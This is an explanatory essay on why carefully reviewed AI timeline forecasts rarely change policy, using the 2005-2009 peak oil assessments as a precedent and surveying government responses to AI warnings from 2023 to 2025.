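# Why carefully reviewed warnings about AI timelines often fail to change policy

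## What a timeline warning is and what counts as changing policy

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Academic researchers, forecasting platforms, policy institutes and AI companies all publish them. They most often forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A timeline becomes a warning when its author adds that governments need to act before that date. Governments received similar warnings about oil between 2005 and 2009, when several reviewed assessments concluded that world production might peak within a few decades. The response to those warnings is the best-documented precedent for the AI case.

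People who work on either subject often complain that careful warnings go unheeded. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what counts as a warning and what counts as heeding it.

### Median dates, probabilities and conditions

An official who asks a forecaster when AGI will arrive might get a median date (the year by which arrival is as likely as not), a probability that it arrives by a given date, or a conditional forecast, which holds only if a stated assumption does. People use these interchangeably, although they mean different things.

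The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) illustrates the difference. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

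The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that "AGI by 2050" leaves out. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does arrive this century gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing one half only in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

Two officials can draw different conclusions from the same forecast. One who hears "2050" may decide that nothing needs doing for twenty years, while one who hears "a 20% chance by 2039" may decide otherwise, especially if the response has a long lead time. Lead time is the time between starting a response and its having the intended effect. A programme that starts in 2026 with a lead time of thirteen years is ready in 2039, and on the panel's figures there is roughly a one in five chance that AGI arrives before then.

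The probability of AGI by a single date can also leave out much of a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* includes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A reader can't infer from that figure when they thought the chance would pass 50%, or whether they thought it ever would.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters made no such allowance. The conditional forecast is probably more useful to a government,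 because it describes roughly what happens if nobody slows development, and a delay caused by policy does not refute it.

Forecasters also define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. The institute's panel had to use a demanding one: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than their median forecast for the full automation of labour.

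Part of that gap reflects a real difference between events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, though software can spread much faster than motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, but their forecasts give governments different lead times. Employment policy can respond to changes in the labour market, whereas a dangerous capability may matter before anyone deploys it widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and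 how much lead time they believed they had.

Many recent forecasts also draw on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series. Time horizons describe existing systems, so a forecaster needs a further assumption to turn them into a timeline. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The measure is attractive because forecasts about it can be checked quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey had closed, METR posted 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos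 model.

### How anyone checks a warning

A report is a reviewed assessment if experts who did not write it checked its evidence and methods before publication. Governments receive AI timelines in many forms, and only some are reviewed assessments.

Peer-reviewed papers fit the description best, but they take longer to appear. The survey with the 69-year gap polled researchers in 2023 and appeared in a journal in October 2025. It was still the most recent large survey Sarma and colleagues could cite when they finished writing in early 2026. Referees can vouch for a survey's sampling, wording and arithmetic, but the answers are still opinions.

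A systematic review searches a whole literature by a stated procedure and accounts for what it finds, which makes it hard for the reviewers to pick only the studies they like. Sarma and colleagues say explicitly that their review is not systematic. Most of the literature on AI timelines is on blogs, forums and prediction platforms, not in indexed journals. Their work did go through RAND's quality assurance and a separate check of every reference. The reference check was necessary because language models drafted most of the text and occasionally invented sources.

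Expert panels either write a joint assessment, as the contributors to the International AI Safety Report do, or answer similar questions at intervals. Checking can continue after publication. According to comments beneath *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the institute revised its report because of an error in how it had framed a survey question. One reader then published a full account of the mistake. Open exchanges like this may catch errors that referees miss, but they depend on someone caring enough to look.

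Published scenarios such as *AI 2027* tell a detailed story with dates. They may draw on expert advice, but no independent referee has to approve them. Their claims are, however, specific enough to grade later. The AI Futures Project has graded its claims in *AI 2027* and estimates that real progress is running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It says its biggest error was about how salient AI would be to the public. This is more accountability than most forecasters accept, although the group did the grading itself.

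Open letters come last in this respect. A signature shows that a person agrees with a statement, and a letter signed by a thousand eminent people may contain no evidence. Officials may still pay more attention to such a letter than to a paper.

Reviewers can establish that an AGI forecast follows from its data and assumptions, but even the strictest review cannot confirm the predicted date. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened yet. Careful review is therefore a weaker guarantee for a timeline warning than for a study of past events.

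### What officials use research for

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of evaluation, spent decades studying what policymakers do with research. The literature that builds on her work usually distinguishes three uses, which *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) defines. Instrumental use means a study leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Conceptual use means it changes how people understand an issue without changing what they decide. Symbolic use means people cite it to legitimize a view they already hold. Weiss's own *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) is less tidy and sets out seven ways of thinking about research use.

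Those who issue warnings generally hope for instrumental use. Weiss thought this was uncommon and mostly confined to small, low-level decisions. AcaWiki's summary of her paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions that must all be met. There must be a well-defined decision and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have identified which information. The findings must be clear, well supported and comprehensible, must arrive while officials are considering the question, and must not conflict with strong political interests. An AI timeline tends to fail the first two conditions. "AGI may arrive in the 2030s" is not tied to any particular decision, and no ministry has jurisdiction over it.

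Conceptual use is easier to achieve. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes Weiss's 1977 argument that officials turn to research mainly to get their bearings on a problem. Even unwelcome findings can be useful for this. In one of her early surveys, Weiss reduced 50 mental health studies to two-page abstracts and asked policymakers, administrators and researchers which they would be likely to rely on. According to *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from a class at which Weiss spoke, she was surprised that respondents rated studies that challenged existing agency policy as more useful. They found these studies useful for rethinking policy but were not promising to act on them.

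AI forecasts may already show the same split between conceptual success and instrumental failure. In *Powerless Predictions*, an essay written a month after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Leicht argued that the major forecasts had reached interested outsiders but had barely affected the strategy of even the policy groups closest to the forecasters. His evidence is his own reading of the 2023 and 2024 campaigns, so his claim is a hypothesis about those years and doesn't show what happened in 2026.

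Symbolic use is the most common of the three among politicians, if the class notes are right that they mostly use research to support positions they already hold. A short timeline suits this purpose well because it can support the case for regulating AI companies as easily as the case for outspending a rival country.

### The steps from warning to policy

For a warning to change policy in the instrumental sense, roughly the following has to happen:

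1. Somebody makes the forecast and others review it.
2. It reaches officials with some power over the matter.
3. Those officials believe it, or at least believe it enough to act.
4. It comes tied to an action they can take.
5. They adopt that action over the objections of people who would lose by it.
6. Agencies carry it out, and do so in time.

Landry and colleagues measured a similar ladder in another field. In 1998 they asked social scientists at 55 Canadian universities how far their research from the previous five years had progressed through a series of stages, from passing the results on to practitioners to seeing them applied. Of the 1,229 who gave usable answers, 29% did not reach the first stage and a third reached the last. These figures probably overstate how much the research was used, because the researchers were reporting on themselves and counted as reaching a stage if it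 happened even "sometimes".

After the first rung, no step stopped more than about a fifth of those who reached it, and most stopped 8 to 15%. A warning with an 85% chance of clearing each of six independent steps has only a 38% chance of clearing them all, so a poor overall record does not prove there is one great obstacle. Landry and colleagues also found that users' receptiveness predicted progress up most of the ladder, while researchers' efforts to focus on users' needs predicted none of it.

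Two of the works above locate the problem for AI at the fourth step. Leicht thinks too few people turn forecasts into political strategy. Sarma and colleagues say that decisionmakers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability how any decision would alter the outcome. They can know that an event has a 20% chance without knowing whether a given policy would reduce that to 10%. Neither work measures how many warnings fail at this step compared with the others.

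Each of the usual explanations for inaction applies to one or more of these steps. Disagreement among experts weakens belief in a warning and makes it harder to choose a response. Forecasters' past errors also weaken belief. Competing interests affect whom officials trust and create the opposition at the fifth step. Short political attention can keep a warning from being heard or end support for a measure before it passes. Lock-in, the tendency of past investments, rules and routines to make it harder to change course, mainly affects whether a policy is adopted and carried out.

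The six steps are better understood as conditions, which may come about in any order, than as a timetable. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise accounts of research use in which a single decision-maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, described decisions that nobody consciously takes. Many offices each make a small move, the moves close off options, and people see only afterwards that a decision has occurred. A warning can affect such a process only if people in those offices already take its content for granted.

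### Why the effect is hard to measure

A policy effect is a change in law, budget, regulation or official planning that would not have happened without the warning. Speeches and hearings do not count by themselves. A policy effect is hard to prove because there is no record of what a government would have done without the warning.

Citations can overstate or understate a report's influence on policy. Symbolic use produces many citations in support of a decision officials had already made. In conceptual use, a report may shape a law by changing the drafters' minds, even if they never cite the report or remember it.

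Whether evidence appears to have changed policy also depends on when researchers check. Weiss studied D.A.R.E., a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs, and which ran in somewhere between 60 and 80% of school districts. Evaluations found that pupils who took it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Districts kept it anyway, some because they valued the contact between children and police. But when Weiss's team interviewed officials in 16 districts about eight years after the first negative results, many districts had cut the programme back or ended it. A researcher who had looked after two years might have concluded that the evidence had no effect. Even the later result is ambiguous, because teenage drug use was no longer a public crisis by then, and districts might have dropped the programme for that reason alone.

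Forecasts can also alter what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may make the predicted advances arrive sooner. A warning can have the opposite effect if it persuades governments to slow development. The original date then passes without the predicted advances, and the forecaster looks like an alarmist.

This biases which warnings people remember. Leicht opens his essay with Laocoon, the seer who begged the Trojans not to trust the wooden horse. People still tell the story because he was right and was ignored. As an invented example, suppose experts issue a hundred warnings, twenty of which would come true if nobody acted, and officials act on half of each kind. Ten sound warnings are ignored and end in disasters that everyone remembers. Another ten are heeded, and little happens. The other eighty were mistaken, and hardly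 anyone recalls them whether officials acted or not. Somebody who collects famous cases will find mostly the first ten and conclude that governments ignore good warnings, though in this example they acted on half of them. A fair test has to select warnings by what experts published at the time, and include those that governments heeded and those that were wrong.

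## The oil depletion assessments of 2005 to 2009 and what governments did with them

The oil warnings of the 2000s suit this kind of test because they were public and tied to dates, and enough years have passed to compare them with events. They concerned peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline. Large reserves remain in the ground at that point, but producers can no longer raise the rate of extraction, so a world that wants more fuel every year has to find a substitute or do without.

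### Why production rises and then falls

Output from a single oil field climbs as its owner drills more wells, levels off, and then falls as the pressure underground drops. Pumping in water or gas slows the fall without preventing it. New fields can make up for a region's declining ones for a while, but eventually they stop doing so, because companies tend to find and exploit the largest fields first. Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues (2009), in *Global Oil Depletion*, estimated that the world had about 70,000 oil fields, of which around 25 supplied a quarter of all crude oil and 100 supplied half.

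A hypothetical region shows how this produces a peak. Suppose its first field yields 100,000 barrels a day in its first year and 10% less in each later year. Companies open one new field every year, and each starts at 80% of the initial output of the one before. The region's production rises from 170,000 barrels a day in the second year to a peak of 269,000 in the sixth. It falls slightly in the seventh because the new field adds 26,000 barrels a day while the older ones lose 27,000. By the end of the peak year, companies have extracted only about a quarter of the oil that the region will ever yield.

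Real regions are less regular, but Sorrell and colleagues found that most of them also peaked well before companies had extracted half of the recoverable oil. In the famous case of the United States, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast in 1956 that production would peak in about 1970. It did, at close to 10 million barrels a day, and by 2005 it had fallen to about 5 million. Both figures come from *Crude Oil* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

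The speed of decline in existing fields matters as much as the date of the world peak. Sorrell and colleagues estimated that output falls by at least 4% a year across all producing fields, and by at least 6.5% a year in fields past their peak. To keep world production level, the industry had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity each year, equivalent to adding Saudi Arabia's capacity every three years. If the decline stayed at 4% a year, the fields producing in 2009 would lose 58% of their output by 2030. Sorrell and colleagues expected the loss to exceed two thirds, because production was moving towards smaller and offshore fields, which decline faster.

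### Three assessments

Robert Hirsch, who had run the federal fusion programme and later managed research in the oil industry, led the first assessment for a US Department of Energy laboratory. In *Peaking of World Oil Production*, Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling (2005) examined how long the world would need to prepare for a peak. They did not predict its date themselves but listed other people's predictions, which ran from 2006 to "no visible peak". They admitted that earlier forecasters had usually placed the peak ten or twenty years ahead and had usually been wrong.

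Hirsch and colleagues based their answer largely on how long machines last. Americans owned about 210 million cars and light trucks, and replacing even half of the cars at the normal rate would take 10 to 15 years. The main alternative sources of fuel were oil sands and heavy oil, liquid fuels made from coal or natural gas, and techniques for getting more out of old fields. Each would need 10 to 20 years of accelerated effort to matter on a world scale. Hirsch and colleagues combined these options into a crash programme, in which every country built as fast as was feasible, and considered starting it 20 years before the peak, 10 years before it, or at the peak itself.

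Hirsch later summarized the results in *Interview with Bob Hirsch* (Andrews, 2009). He said that starting mitigation 20 years before oil production peaked would avoid serious problems. Starting 10 years before would leave the world "in a lot of trouble", and starting at the peak would mean deep trouble for much longer than a decade.

The policy argument is that preparing too late for the peak would cost far more than preparing too early. An uncertain date is then a reason to begin early, so the argument doesn't depend on an accurate forecast, which matters because the forecasters had a bad record. But the programme would have cost trillions of dollars, and to judge whether it was worth that much, an official would need a probability for each possible date and an estimate of the damage in each case. Hirsch and colleagues called for studies to supply these numbers. Sorrell and colleagues later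 objected that the analysis overlooked public transport and electric vehicles, though they also thought it was optimistic in assuming that production would fall by only 2% a year after the peak.

GAO's auditors worked from July 2005 to December 2006 at the request of six members of the House of Representatives. They reviewed the published forecasts, interviewed officials and convened a panel of experts with the National Academy of Sciences. They found that most studies put the peak in oil production somewhere between 2007 and 2040, though two gave ranges that extended into the next century. GAO said the forecasts varied because members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, held most of the world's reserves and did not let independent auditors verify their figures, and because more than 60% of reserves lay in countries where political instability might interfere with production.

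Alternatives to oil in American transport supplied the equivalent of about 1% of the petroleum products the country consumed. The Department of Energy projected that they could displace 4% by 2015 and up to 34% between 2025 and 2030, if the technologies overcame considerable problems. For example, a fuel cell for a hydrogen car cost about $35,000 to make, against $2,000 to $3,000 for a petrol engine. An early peak in oil production would therefore do much more damage than a late one, and GAO thought that an imminent peak with a sharp decline could cause a worldwide recession.

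Officials told GAO that, apart from some studies, none of their agencies' work was designed to address peak oil, and that they had no formal strategy for coordinating their efforts. GAO recommended that the Secretary of Energy establish one. Few warnings about the distant future include such a specific request. GAO named an official with the authority to act and asked for monitoring, analysis and advice to Congress, which cost little. The Departments of Energy and the Interior generally agreed.

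The third assessment was the most thorough. The UK Energy Research Centre, an academic body funded by the country's research councils, asked what evidence there was that physical depletion would constrain the world supply of conventional oil before 2030. Sorrell and colleagues defined conventional oil as crude oil, condensate (a very light oil that separates out of natural gas) and natural gas liquids, excluding oil sands, oil shale and synthetic fuels. They wrote seven technical reports on topics such as reserve estimates, decline rates and forecasting methods, and then a synthesis. Six specialists advised them, some from consultancies that sold oil data and some known for predicting an early peak, and two outside experts reviewed the work.

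Sorrell and colleagues criticised forecasts of both an early and a late peak in oil production. Many who predicted an early peak fitted a curve to past production and extended it. Sorrell and colleagues defended this technique for well-explored regions but thought its users often neglected reserve growth, the tendency of estimates for existing fields to rise over time. Reserve growth had recently added more to world reserves than new discoveries had. They called the assumptions behind forecasts of a peak after 2030 "at best optimistic and at worst implausible". All forecasters had to rely on poor data, and the data were worst for the countries with the most oil.

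Estimates of the total conventional oil the world would produce ran from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels, of which 1,128 billion had been produced by 2007. Despite this spread, the modelled peak fell between 2009 and 2031 under a wide range of assumptions. Each additional billion barrels delayed it by only a few days, because the world burned that much about every twelve days and companies would extract part of any addition only after the peak. A discovery equal to everything Britain had ever produced, about 24 billion barrels, would delay the peak by a few months. To get a peak after 2030, a modeller had to assume a large resource and either slow growth in demand, a steep fall in production after the peak, or both.

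Sorrell and colleagues concluded that conventional oil production would probably peak before 2030 and that there was "a significant risk" of a peak before 2020. They didn't say whether "significant" meant 10% or 40%, but they related the dates to the lead time needed to prepare. If Hirsch was right that preparation took 20 years, governments had to start in 2010, the year after the review appeared, to be ready for a peak in 2030. To be ready for a peak in 2020, they had to have started in 2000, nine years before the review.

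### What governments did

People who say governments ignored these assessments usually cite Sorrell and colleagues, who wrote in their 2009 review that the peak oil debate had had "relatively little influence on energy and climate policy". They added that most governments showed little concern and that several oil companies were publicly dismissive. These remarks are good evidence about the years before 2009, but they can't show how governments received the review because they were published in it.

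In 2008 the British government told the *Guardian* columnist George Monbiot that it saw no need for contingency plans specifically for a peak in oil production before 2020. Officials had studied the risk internally, but the government released their report only years later. Sorrell and colleagues pointed out that many measures against climate change also reduce dependence on oil. Britain had adopted such measures, but for other reasons, so they don't count as an effect of the oil warnings.

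GAO lists its recommendation as closed and implemented, based on an account from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical office. EIA staff had begun a project on long-term oil scenarios, taken part in a US Geological Survey workshop on reserve growth, and held a session on peak oil at their April 2008 conference. More than 600 people attended and heard a presentation on the EIA project, along with talks by Matt Simmons, an investment banker who had predicted a peak between 2007 and 2009, and Peter Jackson of Cambridge Energy Research Associates, a firm that expected no peak before 2020.

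GAO had asked, among other things, for better monitoring to narrow down the date of peak oil production and for regular advice to Congress on which technologies the government should support. The EIA's account covers the monitoring but mentions no advice to Congress and no strategy shared between agencies. Anyone who counted implemented recommendations would score this warning as a success, even though the EIA listed no resulting change in law, budget or regulation. The scenario project was at most a small change in official planning.

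Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland Republican and one of those who had requested GAO's report, was the most persistent champion of the warnings in Congress. In *Peak Oil*, Bartlett (2005) spent an evening hour on the House floor going through the Hirsch report chart by chart. Six months later, in *May 2, 2006 Special Orders Speech*, Bartlett (2006) complained to the House that the report had been "bottled up, apparently, inside the Department of Energy" for several months, and that the Army had been similarly slow to release a Corps of Engineers study that reached much the same conclusion. He said he was still trying to find out why.

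Hirsch gave Andrews a fuller account. He said the laboratory's managers had followed the work, but the final report shocked them, and the director approved it only because she was about to retire. He had heard about her motive secondhand. The laboratory then funded a second study, on the economics of mitigation. After that, according to Hirsch, political appointees in the department made the laboratory stop all work on peak oil, and officials under presidents of both parties had suppressed work on the subject.

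Bartlett's speech supports Hirsch on the delay. No independent source confirms the order to stop, and Hirsch was speaking to a sympathetic interviewer, Andrews, who had co-founded ASPO-USA, an American peak oil association. Some of the department's actions are hard to reconcile with a general policy of silence. The laboratory put the first report on its website and paid for the second. The department agreed with GAO in 2007, and a year later the EIA was discussing a possible peak in front of 600 people. If there was an order, it probably covered one laboratory's research and not the whole subject. An ordinary reluctance to publish bad news without a remedy would explain much of the rest. Hirsch himself gave a similar account of the laboratory's predicament, saying that an official who announces such a problem must immediately say what the government will do about it, and nobody was ready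 to.

Sweden went further than either country. In 2006 a commission chaired by the prime minister, Göran Persson, proposed that the country cut petrol and diesel use in road transport by 40 to 50% by 2020 and stop heating buildings with oil. But the commission was also concerned about the climate, and Persson lost an election that September, so it is difficult to say how much the warnings about supply contributed to the later fall in Swedish oil use.

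### What happened to production

World oil production did not peak in the 2010s. American companies learned to extract oil from shale and other dense rocks by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid so that the oil can flow. American crude production nearly doubled between 2008 and 2015, and in 2018 it passed its 1970 record.

Neither American assessment had given this source of oil a prominent place. Hirsch and colleagues did not include it among the main options they summarised. GAO's appendix on ways to expand supply covered deepwater drilling, oil sands, heavy oil, better recovery from old fields, and oil shale, which has a similar name but is a rock that producers have to heat before it yields oil.

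The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of oil-importing countries, reports in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) that conventional fields supplied 97% of world oil output in 2000 and 77% in 2024. World consumption rose from just under 80 million barrels a day in 2003, the figure Hirsch and colleagues used, to about 100 million in 2024, according to S&P Global's *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies* (2025). Applying the shares to these totals gives about 77 million barrels a day of conventional oil at both dates. The calculation is rough, since it substitutes consumption for production and uses the 2000 share for 2003, but it suggests that nearly all the growth in two decades came from unconventional sources.

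Conventional production may therefore have been close to a plateau for twenty years. We can't tell from two data points whether it rose and fell in between, and a plateau would not prove that geology was the cause. Some OPEC members have held back oil they could have sold, and investors who might have funded a difficult offshore field could choose a shale well that paid back sooner.

Oil fields have declined much as the geologists said they would. The IEA examined the records of about 15,000 oil and gas fields and found that conventional oil fields past their peak lose an average of 5.6% of their output a year. That is somewhat lower than the 6.5% that Sorrell and colleagues gave as a minimum, although the two samples differ. Small fields lose more than 11.6% a year and the largest only 2.7%, and deep offshore fields decline more than twice as fast as those on land. The expectation that decline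 would quicken as production shifted to such fields was therefore sound. Nearly 90% of the money invested in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone on offsetting declines. Shale has made this worse, because shale oil and gas output would drop by more than 35% within a year if companies stopped investing in it.

By 2025 most of the argument about peak oil concerned demand. For several years the IEA's main scenario, based on governments' stated plans, had shown consumption levelling off around 2030. Its 2025 outlook kept that scenario and brought back another, based only on policies already in force, in which consumption keeps rising to 113 million barrels a day in 2050. In both scenarios, the industry must keep replacing the output lost as existing fields decline. The agency estimated that the world would need the equivalent of 25 million barrels a day from new projects over the following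 decade.

World oil supply did fall in 2026, but because of the war with Iran, not depletion. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) reports the IEA's judgement that the conflict had caused the biggest disruption ever to the oil and gas trade, with 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil lost by November. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports the agency's forecast that supply would fall by 4.8 million barrels a day over the year, then recover to a record 108.1 million in 2027. Those figures imply a supply of about 106 million barrels a day in 2025, roughly a quarter more than the world consumed in 2005.

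### How well the forecasts have held up

Some of the predictions were wrong. Hirsch told Andrews in 2009 that he now expected world production to start declining within about five years, and that the world no longer had the 10 or 20 years that two of his scenarios allowed. Several forecasters in his 2005 table had named dates before 2010. Bartlett told the House that the peak was happening "about now", but added that he hoped he was wrong.

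The British review is harder to grade, partly because the result depends on how conventional oil is defined. Shale oil is chemically ordinary light crude, but the IEA classes it as unconventional because of how companies extract it. Under that classification, conventional oil quite possibly peaked or plateaued before 2020. Sorrell and colleagues excluded "shale oil" in their glossary, but in 2009 that phrase often meant oil made by heating oil shale. If oil from fractured wells counts as crude oil under their definition, conventional production has kept growing and has not yet peaked. Even then, their forecast of a probable peak before 2030 still has a few years to come true. If production does peak by then, the reason may be falling demand, whereas Sorrell and colleagues had asked about physical depletion.

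According to the review, a peak in conventional oil would bring a peak in liquid fuels only if other sources could not replace it in time. The review did not assess whether they could, nor did it cover the consequences of a shortage or ways of avoiding one. This was a reasonable limit for researchers who already had seven technical reports to write. But ministers had little reason to care about the output of conventional fields except as it affected whether there would be enough fuel, and they could not judge that without knowing whether other sources could fill the gap.

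Economists had long argued, as the review's opening pages describe, that scarcity raises the price of oil and that a higher price pays for exploration, better recovery and substitutes. Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy, complained in 2006 that those who predicted an early peak treated recoverable oil as a fixed quantity and neglected prices, invention and changes in demand. Hirsch and colleagues partly conceded the point when they wrote that soaring prices would alter their simplified assumptions.

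Bartlett's answer to the economists was a good one in 2005. Oil prices had risen steeply in the 1970s, and the Reagan administration had then given companies tax incentives to drill. They drilled many more wells, but American production continued down Hubbert's curve. "If it is not there, you cannot drill it," he told the House. When prices rose steeply again in the 2000s, American production rose too, because by then companies had a technique for reaching oil that had been there all along. A high price can finance a new method of extraction, but it doesn't guarantee that one will work within the decade.

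For this reason the success of shale doesn't wholly vindicate the optimists. James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2012 that production had grown over the previous century and a half mainly because companies opened up new regions, and less because they got better at working old ones. He thought that era of growth might soon end. Sorrell and colleagues had also doubted that prices would give enough warning. If prices rise only when supply is already tight, and the response takes fifteen years, even an accurate price signal comes too late. Shale wells happened to be small and quick to drill, but the IEA finds that a new conventional project takes almost 20 years on average from exploration licence to first oil.

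Hirsch's estimate of lead times therefore looks more accurate than his estimate of the date. Electric cars, which Sorrell and colleagues said he had overlooked, have spread at about the pace his vehicle replacement figures suggest. In the scenario where governments respond most strongly to the 2026 disruption, the IEA projects that these vehicles will displace more than 11 million barrels of oil a day by 2035, thirty years after his report.

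A government that followed all of his advice would have had mixed results. Shale oil would probably have undercut many of the plants that turned coal into petrol, and such plants have enormous emissions. Sorrell and colleagues calculated that converting a third of the world's proved coal reserves into liquid fuel would release more than 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. More efficient cars, however, would have eased the shortage of 2026, which was caused by a war that none of the three assessments had tried to predict.

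## What AI timeline warnings have changed so far, 2023 to 2026

Twenty years of production figures are available for judging the oil warnings, but the record of AI warnings is less than four years old, and governments were still adding to it in December 2026. Their responses range from statements that commit nobody to anything, through voluntary commitments and bills that have not passed, to binding rules. The reasons officials gave for acting also matter, because many famous warnings about AI contain no dates, and a law passed after a forecast may have been passed for other reasons.

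### The letters of 2023 and the British response

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

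On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement did not forecast when dangerous systems would arrive, so readers could tell that the signatories thought the matter urgent, but not whether they expected such systems in five years or thirty.

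The British government did more than any other in response. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, mainly to give Britain some capability of its own. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test companies' models for dangerous capabilities. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October. He then told people not to lose sleep over the risk, since some experts thought extinction would never happen.

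Heads of government rarely quote a warning when explaining a new institution, so Sunak's doing so is good evidence that the warning affected policy. But the taskforce's funding came before the statement, so the warnings probably changed its purpose more than its budget. Forecasts of dates had a minor role. Officials published scenarios for AI in 2030 to accompany the speech, but these only helped delegates prepare for the international summit on AI safety, which Sunak had already announced in June.

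At that summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

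Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute within days. The United States had set up a similar body in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But both bodies continued to evaluate models.

### The American order of 2023 and its repeal

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House, including a promise to test their models before release. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to notify the government and share its safety test results. That threshold was several times what outside analysts thought GPT-4 had needed. The rule was binding, but it only required companies to report what they were doing and didn't restrict it.

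Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard what voice cloning could do, and that these had made an impression on him. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, which Reed said gave him plenty more to worry about. Forecasts of AGI don't appear in the account, though they may have influenced the staff who drafted Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

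The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The reporting requirement had lasted less than fifteen months. It ended even though many forecasters had brought their AGI dates forward in that time.

In the autumn of 2023, U.S. senators held nine closed forums on AI, including one on doomsday scenarios. Senate leaders published a "roadmap" for legislation in May 2024, but it did not lead to any law on advanced AI.

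### State laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His stated objections were to the bill's approach rather than to the warning behind it. He said that a rule based on size and cost might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that regulation should rest on evidence about how these systems behave. He added that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

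Newsom then asked a group of academics to propose something better. They published a draft, took public comments and issued a final report in June 2025. They were unsure whether the people who feared the most extreme risks were right, but argued that inaction would be extremely harmful if those people were. Hirsch had made much the same argument about oil.

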